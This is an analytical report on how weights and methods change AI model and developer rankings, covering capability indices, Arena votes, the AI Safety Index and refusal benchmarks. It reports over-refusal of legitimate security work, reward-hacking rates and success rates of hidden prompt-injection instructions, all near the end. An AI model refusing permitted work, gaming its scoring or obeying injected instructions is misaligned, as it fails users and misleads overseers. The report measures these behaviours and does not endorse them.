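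The top-ranked model changed in November because developers released new models, not because the ranking rules changed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. A day later, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored slightly higher than Carbon.

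Fable 5.2's lead also depends on the effort setting. The blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at maximum effort. One setting lower, it ties with the other leaders at 62.

Choosing different subjects produces a different winner. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on the researchers' own benchmark, although they consider it bad at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, quantitative trading and materials science. They chose fields where they expect the strongest models to have the most impact, and deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. Artificial Analysis also finds GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2 in building interactive 3D scenes and in its robotics test, but neither result counts towards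 the Intelligence Index.

### Reordering the leaders by category

We can test how much the order of the leading models depends on the equal weights in version 5. If one category's weight doubles from 25% to 50% and the other three share the rest equally, a model's new total is

(2T + C) / 3,

where T is its old total and C is its score in that category. A model that trails another overall therefore overtakes it only if it leads that category by more than twice the overall gap.

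Artificial Analysis's science category gives 60% of its weight to Terminal-Bench-Science and 40% to CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions. The company reported both results for four models. The last two columns below were calculated for this report from those results and are not scores the company published.

| Model | Version 5 total | Science | Total with science doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
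| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 59.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | 62.4 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 38.4 | 43.5 |

Doubling the weight on science puts Astra first. If science has strict priority, Sol also passes Opus 5.5, which drops to third of the four. Astra and Opus 5.5 switch places when science has about 35% of the weight, though the exact weight could be anywhere from 25% to 42% because the company rounds its totals to whole numbers. Astra's physics score comes from its high effort setting, not its maximum, but Astra would still lead with science doubled if it scored more than 60% on physics at maximum effort.

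The published scores allow only partial answers for the other categories. If coding counted double, Opus 5.5 would stay ahead of Astra unless Astra beat it by more than about 11 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Opus 5.5's predecessor, Claude Opus 5, trailed Astra by 10 points on that test. Opus 5.5 would probably also stay ahead if general knowledge counted double, because it leads on both AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond.

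A single good result can do little for a model's overall position. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, but it trailed Opus 5.5 by 12 points overall. To overtake it, Kimi would need a lead of more than 24 points across a whole category. Kimi also scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with Astra's 63%, so the two terminal tests overlap less than their shared format suggests.

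Changing the weights has the largest effect on models with uneven scores. In Raschka's gallery, Mistral Large 4 has a high score for knowledge work and a low one for science. Its total would rise from 26.0 to 30.9 if knowledge work counted double, and fall to 21.7 if science counted double.

Giving one test strict priority over the others would change the leader much more often, because six different models lead at least one of the nine tests. Opus 5.5 leads three, Astra leads two, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder Full lead one each. Gemini 4 Argon would rank first if AutomationBench-AA had priority, since it leads that test with 78%, but it scores only 50 on the whole index.

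### Why overall rankings usually agree

Changing the weights can easily change the leader, but it often leaves most of a long list in nearly the same order. This happens because, as the statistician Samuel Wilks showed in 1938, the correlation between two weighted sums of positively correlated criteria approaches 1 as the number of criteria grows, unless a few criteria dominate the weights.

A simple case makes the result easier to see. Suppose n standardised tests all have the same correlation r with one another, and two people use weights u₁ to uₙ and v₁ to vₙ, each set summing to 1. The correlation between their totals is

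(r + (1 − r)Σuᵢvᵢ) / √[(r + (1 − r)Σuᵢ²)(r + (1 − r)Σvᵢ²)].

The r at the start of each bracket comes from what the tests have in common. The weights affect only the terms multiplied by 1 − r, and these terms shrink as the number of tests grows because each weight becomes smaller.

Suppose an index has four equally weighted categories, and scores in any two of them correlate at 0.7. Doubling one category's weight, from 25% to 50% of the total, produces new totals that correlate at 0.98 with the old ones. The correlation between old and new totals falls to 0.94 if the categories correlate at 0.3, and to 0.87 if they are unrelated. Weights also matter less when there are more tests. If two people each draw their weights at random between 0 and 1, and the tests correlate at 0.7, their totals correlate at about 0.97 with four tests, 0.99 with ten and over 0.99 with forty.

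This agreement is weaker among models of similar strength. Suppose tests correlate at 0.7 because a shared ability accounts for 70% of the variance in each. Among leading models, the variance of that ability might be only a tenth as large. If the variance of the more specific skills stays the same, the correlation between tests in that group is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.30), or about 0.19. The order of the leaders then depends mostly on the specific skills, and therefore on how the tests are weighted, even though changing the weights hardly affects the full ranking.

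### How much do benchmarks share?

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a shared ability in the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's six benchmarks include IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories. The paper compared several statistical models of how the questions relate to one another, testing how well each one reproduced the correlations between questions and how well it predicted held-out answers.

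| Structure | Error in fitting correlations (RMSEA, lower is better) | Prediction of held-back answers (AUC, 0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate ability for each benchmark, with nothing shared | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One general ability plus one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The third structure, a bifactor model, did best or tied for best among these three on both measures. The results support a strong general ability, but not the view that benchmarks measure only that ability. The general ability rose reliably with model size. Most benchmark-specific abilities had little relation to size, apart from the one for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy test.

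Weights matter most when a group of models is stronger in one specific ability and weaker in another. Models labelled as instruction-tuned on the leaderboard had an IFEval-specific ability 1.82 units higher on the study's scale than other models, but a MuSR-specific ability 1.03 units lower. The MuSR estimate was less stable across samples of questions. If both results hold, shifting weight from MuSR to IFEval would favour instruction-tuned models over others with the same general ability. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may impair more flexible reasoning, but their data are observational and can't establish the cause.

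The leaderboard covered open models and older benchmarks. It also included many variants of the same few base models, so its 4,000 entries are far from independent. The shared ability could be stronger or weaker among today's leading models.

### A scale fitted to the data

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, uses a shared ability to build its scale. Instead of choosing a weight for each benchmark, it estimates one capability value for each model and two values for each benchmark: its difficulty D and its slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score of a model with capability C is

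1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 would be expected to score 50%, one with 150 would score 73%, and one with 160 would score 88%. The fitting procedure finds the values that bring all the expected scores as close as possible to the actual ones. Because each benchmark has its own difficulty, the method can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models link those tests.

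The benchmarks still have unequal influence, but the data determine how much each one has. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar capability more clearly, so it has more effect on their estimates. A benchmark on which a model scores close to 0% or 100% has little effect on that model's estimate, because the curve is nearly flat there. Saturated tests therefore lose influence over the strongest models' estimates even if no one removes them.

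Fitting a single capability value to benchmark results avoids arguments about exact weights, but the choice of benchmarks still sets priorities. If most of them test coding and mathematics, the value will mainly reflect those skills. A single value also can't show that one model is better at coding and another at science, so someone who needs only one of those skills would do better to look at the relevant benchmarks.

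### Large changes at the top of a stable ranking

Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by their own estimates of general ability. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the original and a Kendall's tau of 0.66. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% did, whereas 64% of the bottom 1% stayed at the bottom.

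Different weights explain only part of this change. The original ranking averages benchmark scores. The new one weights each question by how well it reflects general ability and excludes skill specific to one benchmark. The statistical model also accounts for each model's size, how its developer tuned it and which contributor submitted it. The 0.86 therefore reflects all these adjustments together, and changing the weights alone could have a smaller effect.

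Only one of the roughly 40 models in the original top 1% remained there after the adjustment. Randomly shuffling the top 400 models would leave about four of the original top 40 in the top 40. The difference is small enough to be luck, but it fits the idea that the models at the very top owed their positions partly to strengths on particular benchmarks, which raise an average but not the estimate of general ability.

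Hardy and colleagues conclude that the highest positions are very sensitive to noise, but that depends on what a reader counts as noise. Someone who needs a model to follow precise instructions would want an exceptional IFEval score to count, even if it is weak evidence of the model's general ability. Hardy and colleagues make a similar point about contributors, who account for about 9% of the variation in scores. Differences between contributors are noise to someone comparing architectures but useful to someone comparing training methods.

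### Rankings across types of prompt

Rankings based on votes also have hidden weights, because each subject counts in proportion to the number of votes it receives. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast on LMArena (now Arena) from April to July 2025. They used language models and manual checks to sort the prompts into 400 narrow topics, 53 broader categories and 8 main groups. About 30% of the prompts were about software development and AI.

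A hypothetical model that wins 60% of its comparisons on software prompts and 45% on all others would win 49.5% overall with software at 30% of prompts, slightly below average. If software made up half the prompts, it would win 52.5%. It would win exactly half its comparisons at a software share of one third, so a small change in who uses the site could move it from below average to above.

Jung and colleagues found that model rankings varied between types of prompt. They also identified the categories whose rankings differed most and least from the overall ranking. When they sorted the prompts again using different numbers of topics, 86% of the prompts they compared stayed in the same group, either the categories that differed most or those that differed least.

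Some of this variation must still be sampling error. If the votes were spread evenly, each model would have fewer than 100 votes in each of the 53 broader categories, so its win rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. In each of the 400 narrow topics, it would have about 13 votes and a standard error of about 14 points. Jung and colleagues chose 400 topics as a compromise, because narrower topics describe the prompts better but make any two models' scores harder to tell apart.

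Some of the votes were also on prompts that reveal little about capability. More than 1,000 prompts contained only a greeting such as "hi there", and 205 were about how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Voters chose a winner for 79% of the greetings, compared with 72.5% of all prompts, even though the two answers to a greeting are often almost the same.

In more recent Arena rankings, individual models' positions vary widely by category. In the October 2026 results that IT之家 reported, GPT-6 Astra was outside the top ten overall, ninth in coding and second in front-end web development. Gemini 4 Argon led the overall and coding rankings but was not in the top three for front-end development. The coding ranking is weak evidence of a real difference between the two models, because only 20 points separated first place from ninth and Argon's interval was ±17. The front-end ranking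 also used higher effort settings for some models.

Changing the kind of evaluation can move a model further in the rankings than changing the weights within a single evaluation. In those Arena results, Gemini 4 Argon was first and GPT-6 Astra was outside the top ten. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, released about a week later, Astra was second and Argon was sixth, eight points behind the leader. Arena measures which answers its users prefer, whereas most of the index's tests check whether a model completes a task or gives a correct answer.

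## How far safety rankings of developers and models move

Safety rankings either grade companies on how carefully they develop and release AI or score models on how they behave in tests. In the AI Safety Index, the main ranking of companies, the weights hardly affect the top three, because the same three companies do best in every area. Model rankings can be much more sensitive to the weights, because a model that refuses more harmful requests often refuses more harmless ones too.

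### How the AI Safety Index forms its scores

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, produces the scores in four steps:

1. Its staff collect evidence on each indicator from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies.
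2. A panel of seven outside experts reads the evidence. Each reviewer gives every company a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise.
3. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain.
4. It averages the six domain scores.

The overall score is therefore an average in which each domain counts for one sixth. Readers can try other weights for the domains but not for the indicators within them, because each reviewer decides how much an indicator matters and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an older Stanford ranking of developers, is easier to recalculate. It gives one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators, so anyone can drop some or count others twice. But a topic's weight in that index depends on how many indicators cover it.

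The number of indicators in each domain also matters in the AI Safety Index. Governance and Accountability has four, while Information Sharing has ten. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each Governance indicator would make up 4.2% of the overall score and each Information Sharing indicator 1.7%. Three of the four Governance indicators are about whistleblowing, which would then count for 12.5%. The four indicators based on model safety benchmarks would together count for 7.4%. The index mostly ranks companies on what they do and disclose, so a high rank is weak evidence that a company's models behave safely.

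These are the grades, with the overall scores in the last column:

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance and Accountability | Information Sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 2.01 |
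| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.33 |

The institute appears to round scores down to the nearest letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+, although it is 0.04 short of a B−. OpenAI's 2.28 earns a C in the scorecard because a C+ starts at 2.3, though one passage of the report has a C+. The domain grades seem to follow the same rule. Converting them back to numbers and averaging them gives every company a lower score than the published one, with gaps ranging from 0.06 points for Google DeepMind to 0.31 for Z.ai. Two companies with the same letter grade in a domain can therefore be up to 0.4 points apart, or up to 0.7 if both have an F.

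### First place and the top three

The calculations below use the published grades, but they are not the institute's own.

By letter grade, Anthropic dominates OpenAI, and OpenAI dominates Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind has a higher grade than each of the other six companies in every domain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore come first, second and third under any positive weights. One company dominates the other in 31 of the 36 pairs, a far larger share than the two of six in the four-system example.

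Under a strict order of priority, OpenAI ranks first on the finer scores behind the letter grades only if Risk Assessment is the top domain. All three leaders have a C+ in that domain, but the institute reports that OpenAI leads it because of a broader set of evaluations and more varied outside testing. Anthropic leads the other five domains, so it wins in 600 of the 720 possible orders of the six domains, and OpenAI wins in the other 120.

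Under a weighted average, OpenAI would need much more help. Across the six domains, Anthropic's scores add up to 2.28 points more than OpenAI's. If OpenAI leads by d on Risk Assessment, Anthropic must lead by 2.28 + d on the other five domains together. With equal weights on those five, the switching weight for Risk Assessment is

(2.28 + d) / (2.28 + 6d).

A C+ runs from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so OpenAI's lead on Risk Assessment must be less than 0.4. To come first overall, it needs at least about 57% of the weight on Risk Assessment, or 83% if its lead is only 0.1. The threshold could be much lower if all the remaining weight went to Existential Safety, where both companies have a D+ and may be nearly level.

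Second place is also slightly less certain than the letter grades suggest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a C for Current Harms and a B− for Information Sharing, and the published grades don't show which is ahead. Putting one of those domains first might therefore move Google DeepMind into second place. But no set of weights or order of priority could move another company into the top three, because Google DeepMind's higher letter grades mean its finer scores are higher too.

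The agreement between domains is weaker evidence than it looks because the reviewers rely mostly on public information, so a company that publishes more can earn higher grades in several domains at once. The institute acknowledges that this reliance makes it hard to tell poor practices from limited disclosure. The letter values for Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks have a correlation of 0.95 across the nine companies, so each domain adds little information about the ranking beyond what the other provides.

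The survey may have a similar effect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned it and hold the top five places. Answering may have raised their grades by giving reviewers more evidence, or companies with more to report may have been more willing to answer. Completing the survey is also one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing, so it earns some credit directly.

### Places four to nine

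Below the top three, the order depends mainly on the Current Harms domain, which covers safety benchmark results, protections such as watermarks, reported incidents and military use. The other five domains mostly cover a company's testing, policies, research and disclosure. The correlation between Current Harms and Risk Assessment is only 0.60.

Dominance does not determine the order of five pairs of developers. In each pair, one developer has the higher grade in Current Harms and the other has the higher grade in at least one other domain. Meta, for example, has higher grades than Z.ai in four domains and the same grade in Existential Safety, but it has a D− in Current Harms and Z.ai has a C−. The table shows the order based on letter-grade values as the weight on Current Harms changes, with the remaining weight split equally among the other five domains.

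| Weight on Current Harms | Places four to nine |
|---|---|
| Under 3% | Meta, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral |
| 3% to 10.5% | Meta, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral |
| 10.5% to 36% | Meta, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral |
| 36% to 39% | Meta, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral |
| 39% to 44% | Alibaba Cloud, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral |
| Over 44% | Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral |

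If Current Harms has strict priority, Meta falls from fourth to sixth, behind two companies that have not published a safety framework. On the finer scores, Meta could be seventh, because DeepSeek also has a D− in that domain.

This ranking would be defensible for someone who cares mainly about what AI products do now. One reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a $375 million jury finding. Reviewers also judged Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results stronger than expected. Someone more concerned about future systems could reply that benchmarks and past incidents are weak evidence of how a company would handle a far more capable model. The institute treats benchmark performance as a minimum and lists several harms that the domain leaves out, including the concentration of power and effects on education.

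The methods conflict most clearly over xAI and Z.ai. Z.ai has the higher published score, 0.88 to 0.65. But their letter grades differ in only three domains, and xAI leads in two of them, Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks. xAI therefore ranks above Z.ai in two thirds of the strict-priority orders (480 of 720). Z.ai's average is higher because of a single large lead in Current Harms, where it has a C− and xAI has an F. The mean win rate, which doesn't count the size of that lead, is 32% for both companies.

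The letter grades probably make xAI look closer to Z.ai than it is. They give a switching weight of 10.5%, but the published overall scores imply a lower one. Z.ai leads by 0.23 points overall, which is 1.38 points summed over the six domains. Its lead on Current Harms must be less than 2 points, because its C− is below 2.0 and xAI's F can't be below 0. xAI can therefore lead by at most about 0.62 points on the other five domains combined, so the weight on Current Harms would have to fall to about 6% or less before xAI overtook Z.ai. If Z.ai's lead on Current Harms is under 1.38 points, xAI would stay behind even at a weight of zero.

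The same check supports the figure for Meta and Z.ai. The published scores are consistent with a switching weight from 37% to 49%, and the letter values give 44%.

Rounding to letter grades reverses the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. They have the same letter in five domains and differ only in Governance, where Alibaba Cloud has a D− and Z.ai has an F. Alibaba Cloud's letters average 0.68 to Z.ai's 0.57, but Z.ai is 0.01 points ahead in the published scores. That lead must come from differences too small to change a letter.

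A gap of 0.01 is also too small to support a ranking. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade from a D to a D+, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.007. Two such changes for Alibaba Cloud would put it ahead.

### Equal weights and Existential Safety

The institute stresses that companies need to plan for existential risk, and it gives the Existential Safety domain the same stated weight as the others. But six of the nine companies have an F in this domain and the best grade is a D+, so it does little to separate them. The covariance formula for effective weights, applied to the numerical values of the letter grades, gives the domain only 11% of the influence on the ranking, compared with 20% for Governance and Accountability and 15% for Current Harms.

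Requiring a minimum grade in every domain would make low grades count for more. If the minimum were a D, the three leaders would pass and the other six companies would fail. If it were a C−, all nine would fail, because none reaches that grade in Existential Safety. A geometric mean of the letter values would also tie the six lower companies at zero, since each has at least one F.

These results depend on treating an F as zero, which is only a convention for converting grades. An F covers any score below 0.7, so some of the six companies may have made more progress than others. For example, the institute credits Meta with starting to engage with frontier risks but gives it the same Existential Safety grade as Mistral.

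### Changes between editions

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), had the same top three in the same order. The scores for fourth to eighth place were much closer together than they are now, with xAI at 1.17, Z.ai at 1.12, Meta at 1.10, DeepSeek at 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud at 0.98. By the summer, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth, Alibaba Cloud had risen from eighth to sixth, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. For the eight companies in both editions, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.79.

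Small changes in weight could have altered the winter ranking. xAI had an F for Current Harms, and Z.ai had a D. With the other domains weighted equally, Z.ai would have taken fourth place if Current Harms had counted for somewhere between 19% and 31% instead of 16.7%.

The fall of xAI in the summer, by contrast, owes little to priorities. Its grades fell in four domains, and in the other two it already had an F:

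| Domain | xAI, winter | xAI, summer | Meta, winter | Meta, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D− | D | D+ |
| Current Harms | F | F | D+ | D− |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | D | D+ | C− |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and Accountability | D | F | D | D+ |
| Information Sharing | C | D | D− | D+ |

Part of this decline may reflect missing evidence, because for the first time since the index's first edition, xAI did not return the survey. Reviewers also cited problems including gaps in xAI's testing for dangerous capabilities and reports that its Grok models had produced sexualised images of minors.

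Meta's improvement depends more on the weights, because it rose in four domains and fell in Current Harms. With letter grades converted to numbers, its overall score would have dropped if Current Harms had counted for more than about 35% of it. The institute had also added indicators for major safety incidents and military use to that domain, so Meta's lower grade there could reflect the new criteria, worse performance on the old ones, or both.

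### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Criteria conflict more directly in tests of models. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on the harmful ones, so an evaluator also has to check whether it answers harmless ones.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a collection of tests assembled at Stanford, evaluated 24 models on five benchmarks. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam consist of harmful requests, XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, and BBQ tests for social bias. If all five count equally, harmful requests have at least three times as much weight as harmless ones.

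*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark, quantifies the trade-off by testing models on 1,010 requests about weapons of mass destruction, political violence and crime. Experts wrote the requests and, for each one, four to seven yes-or-no questions for judging the answer. Every harmful request has a harmless counterpart. The risk score measures how much potentially harmful content a model provides, and the over-refusal score measures how often it refuses the harmless versions. Both run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

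| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 | 13.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 | 39.1 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the averages in the last column are not from the paper. The two scores rank the models in exactly opposite orders, so all four are on the Pareto front and dominance settles none of the six pairs. o1 has the best average under equal weights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk. Claude leads o1 by 7.6 points on risk and trails it by 16.6 on over-refusal, so the switching weight for risk is

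16.6 / (16.6 + 7.6) = 69%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes first when the weight is above about 69%, o1 when it is between about 8% and 69%, and DeepSeek-R1 when it is below about 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is on the Pareto front but does not come first under any weights.

Scale Labs' *Fortress*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, ranks models by risk score and shows the over-refusal score in brackets. This puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet first among these four models, and a more cautious model would rank above it however many harmless requests that model refused. Readers can still see the over-refusal scores and apply their own weights.

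Normalisation also affects this ranking. The risk scores span 64 points and the over-refusal scores only 22, so min-max rescaling makes each point of over-refusal count nearly three times as much as a point of risk. When the rescaled scores are weighted equally, o1 is still first and Gemini 2.5 Pro moves up to second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has the lowest risk score, falls from second to a tie for last with DeepSeek-R1.

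### What a refusal costs

A weight of 69% is hard to judge in the abstract. It becomes easier if we ask how often harmful requests occur and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose one in every 100 requests on these sensitive subjects is harmful, and treat the two scores as rates of error. Compared with o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes 7.6 fewer errors per 100 harmful requests and 16.6 more per 100 harmless ones. There are 99 harmless requests for each harmful one, so Claude is the better choice only if a harmful answer is more than

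99 × 16.6 / 7.6 ≈ 216

times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. For help with a biological weapon, most people would probably accept a far higher ratio. For help with a small fraud, many would not. This is a good reason to publish separate scores for different kinds of harm, because no single weight on refusal suits them all.

An unnecessary refusal also harms some users more than others. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes 2,390 real interactions from a college competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate defensive purpose, but 12.2% of the conversations ended in an outright refusal. The rate was 43.8% for strengthening systems against attack, 34.3% for analysing malware, and zero for analysing logs, which involves little vocabulary associated with attacks.

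Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a request when it contained terms associated with attacks, even when users explained that they were defending a system. A company choosing a model for its security team should therefore give over-refusal more weight than one choosing a public chatbot, and should measure it on security work, because a low average across all subjects could hide a high rate in security. The competition is a narrow setting, so these figures may not apply to professional teams.

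### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers. The company calls this combination a "refusal-weighted mean" because it gives refusals priority. The index draws on five tests: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and AA-Safety-Adversarial. The company developed the last of these itself to check whether refusals hold up when users try to get around them.

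The effect of such a score depends on both the weights and the type of mean. Suppose an evaluator used an ordinary average with two thirds of the weight on refusing harmful requests. A model that refused every request would score 67, beating a model that refused 60% of harmful requests and answered 75% of harmless ones, which would score 65. A geometric mean would give the first model zero, whatever the weights. An index meant to stop a model from winning by refusing everything therefore needs both a second criterion and a rule that sharply lowers the score of a model that fails it.

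Artificial Analysis gives a sensible reason for favouring refusals. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, such as those involving child safety. Most people would accept some unnecessary refusals in these cases. The company plans to add more nuanced harms later, and the students' experience suggests that the same weights would be harder to defend for those.

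An index also gives a weight of zero to any risk outside its scope. The company published the index with a taxonomy of risks that it developed with NVIDIA, Microsoft and others. The taxonomy covers cybersecurity, content, data protection, human–AI interaction and bias. The first version of the index leaves out the last three because the right response in those areas often depends on judgement or context. A model could flatter users, manipulate them or reveal personal data without losing any points. The index is therefore better suited to excluding models with weak safeguards than to deciding which model is safest overall.

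Testing conditions may affect a ranking as much as the weights given to its criteria. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weights models itself, without separate safety filters, to simulate what a motivated person could do with each model. The comparison is fair for judging the risk of misuse, because anyone who downloads an open-weights model can leave out the filters. It is less useful to a company that plans to run an open-weights model behind its own filter, which could block requests that the model alone would answer.

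### Safety beyond refusal

Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real use, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might respond well at first but provide harmful information later in the conversation. If models differ in how often this happens, adding longer conversations to a test could change their ranking even if the weights stay the same.

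Other collections of tests use a broader definition of safety. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes a set of benchmarks that the Future of Life Institute uses as one of its indicators for Current Harms. They cover resistance to misuse, appropriate refusals, honesty under pressure, ethical restraint and calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model can be good at refusing dangerous requests and still be overconfident or dishonest, so its combined score depends on how much weight each of these traits gets.

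EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an index that tests whether models favour authoritarian politics, distort history, help with socially harmful requests or endorse limits on human rights. The index scores each dimension from 0 to 100 and weights them all equally. These dimensions barely overlap with the tests for weapons and cyberattacks in the Artificial Analysis index. The two indices could rank the same models differently without either being wrong, because they measure different things under the name "safety".

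The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December, covers misuse, safeguards and the behaviour of AI agents. Gray Swan developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, and those 12 cover cybersecurity, data protection, content safety, human–AI interaction and bias. An equal average of all 17 would give those 12 benchmarks 71% of the weight and each of the other five 6%. One of the five measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

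Results on two of the benchmarks differ sharply. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports these figures, where lower is again better:

| Test | Among the lowest rates | Among the highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
| Following malicious instructions hidden in outside content | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

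Google's models are among the best on one test and the worst on the other, but the two results come from different models. A ranking of developers can therefore depend on which model represents each company. Google's place could change depending on whether an evaluator uses its most capable model, its most widely used one or the average of all its models. These figures can't establish that Google neglects reward hacking, or that Gemini 4 Argon would do badly on that test.

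The reward-hacking test has only 25 scenarios, so a difference of a tenth of a point among the top models is not a sound basis for choosing between them. The gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is much more likely to be real. The lowest rate in Gray Swan's own announcement is 0.7%, in a list of models that doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows that capability and safety rankings can lead a buyer to different models. It came first on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, but hidden instructions succeeded against it in 64.7% of attempts. A company whose coding agent reads web pages or files from strangers would do better to set a maximum attack success rate first, then compare the coding scores of the models that stay within it.

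## Who sets the priorities

A company that knows how it will use a coding agent can set its own limit on successful attacks, but the publisher of a general ranking has to set priorities for readers with many different uses.

### Ways to obtain weights

In most AI rankings, the publisher chooses the weights. This is quick, and publishers know the flaws of their own tests, but readers who disagree with the publisher's priorities still get a ranking based on them.

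A panel of experts adds opinions but doesn't necessarily make the weights easier to see. In the AI Safety Index, for example, each reviewer privately decides how much an indicator matters. The best people to score the systems may not be the best to weight the criteria. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) separates the two jobs. Subject matter experts advise on how well each option performs, while "decision stakeholders" supply preferences.

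In another method, people divide 100 points among the criteria. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual, illustrates this with a family choosing between seven toasters. The family gives 30 points to price, 25 to an adjustable slot, 15 each to a warming rack and even toasting, 10 to drawbacks and 5 to a reheat setting. Because the total is fixed, they can give more points to one criterion only by taking them from another.

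The analytic hierarchy process breaks the task into pairs. People state how many times more important one criterion is than another, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose someone rates safety as three times as important as capability, capability as three times as important as cost-efficiency, and safety as five times as important as cost-efficiency. The first two answers imply that the last should have been nine, so no set of weights fits all three. A common solution is to take the geometric mean of each criterion's ratios, counting 1 for the comparison with itself:

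- Safety: (1 × 3 × 5)^(1/3) = 2.47
- Capability: (1/3 × 1 × 3)^(1/3) = 1
- Cost-efficiency: (1/5 × 1/3 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.41

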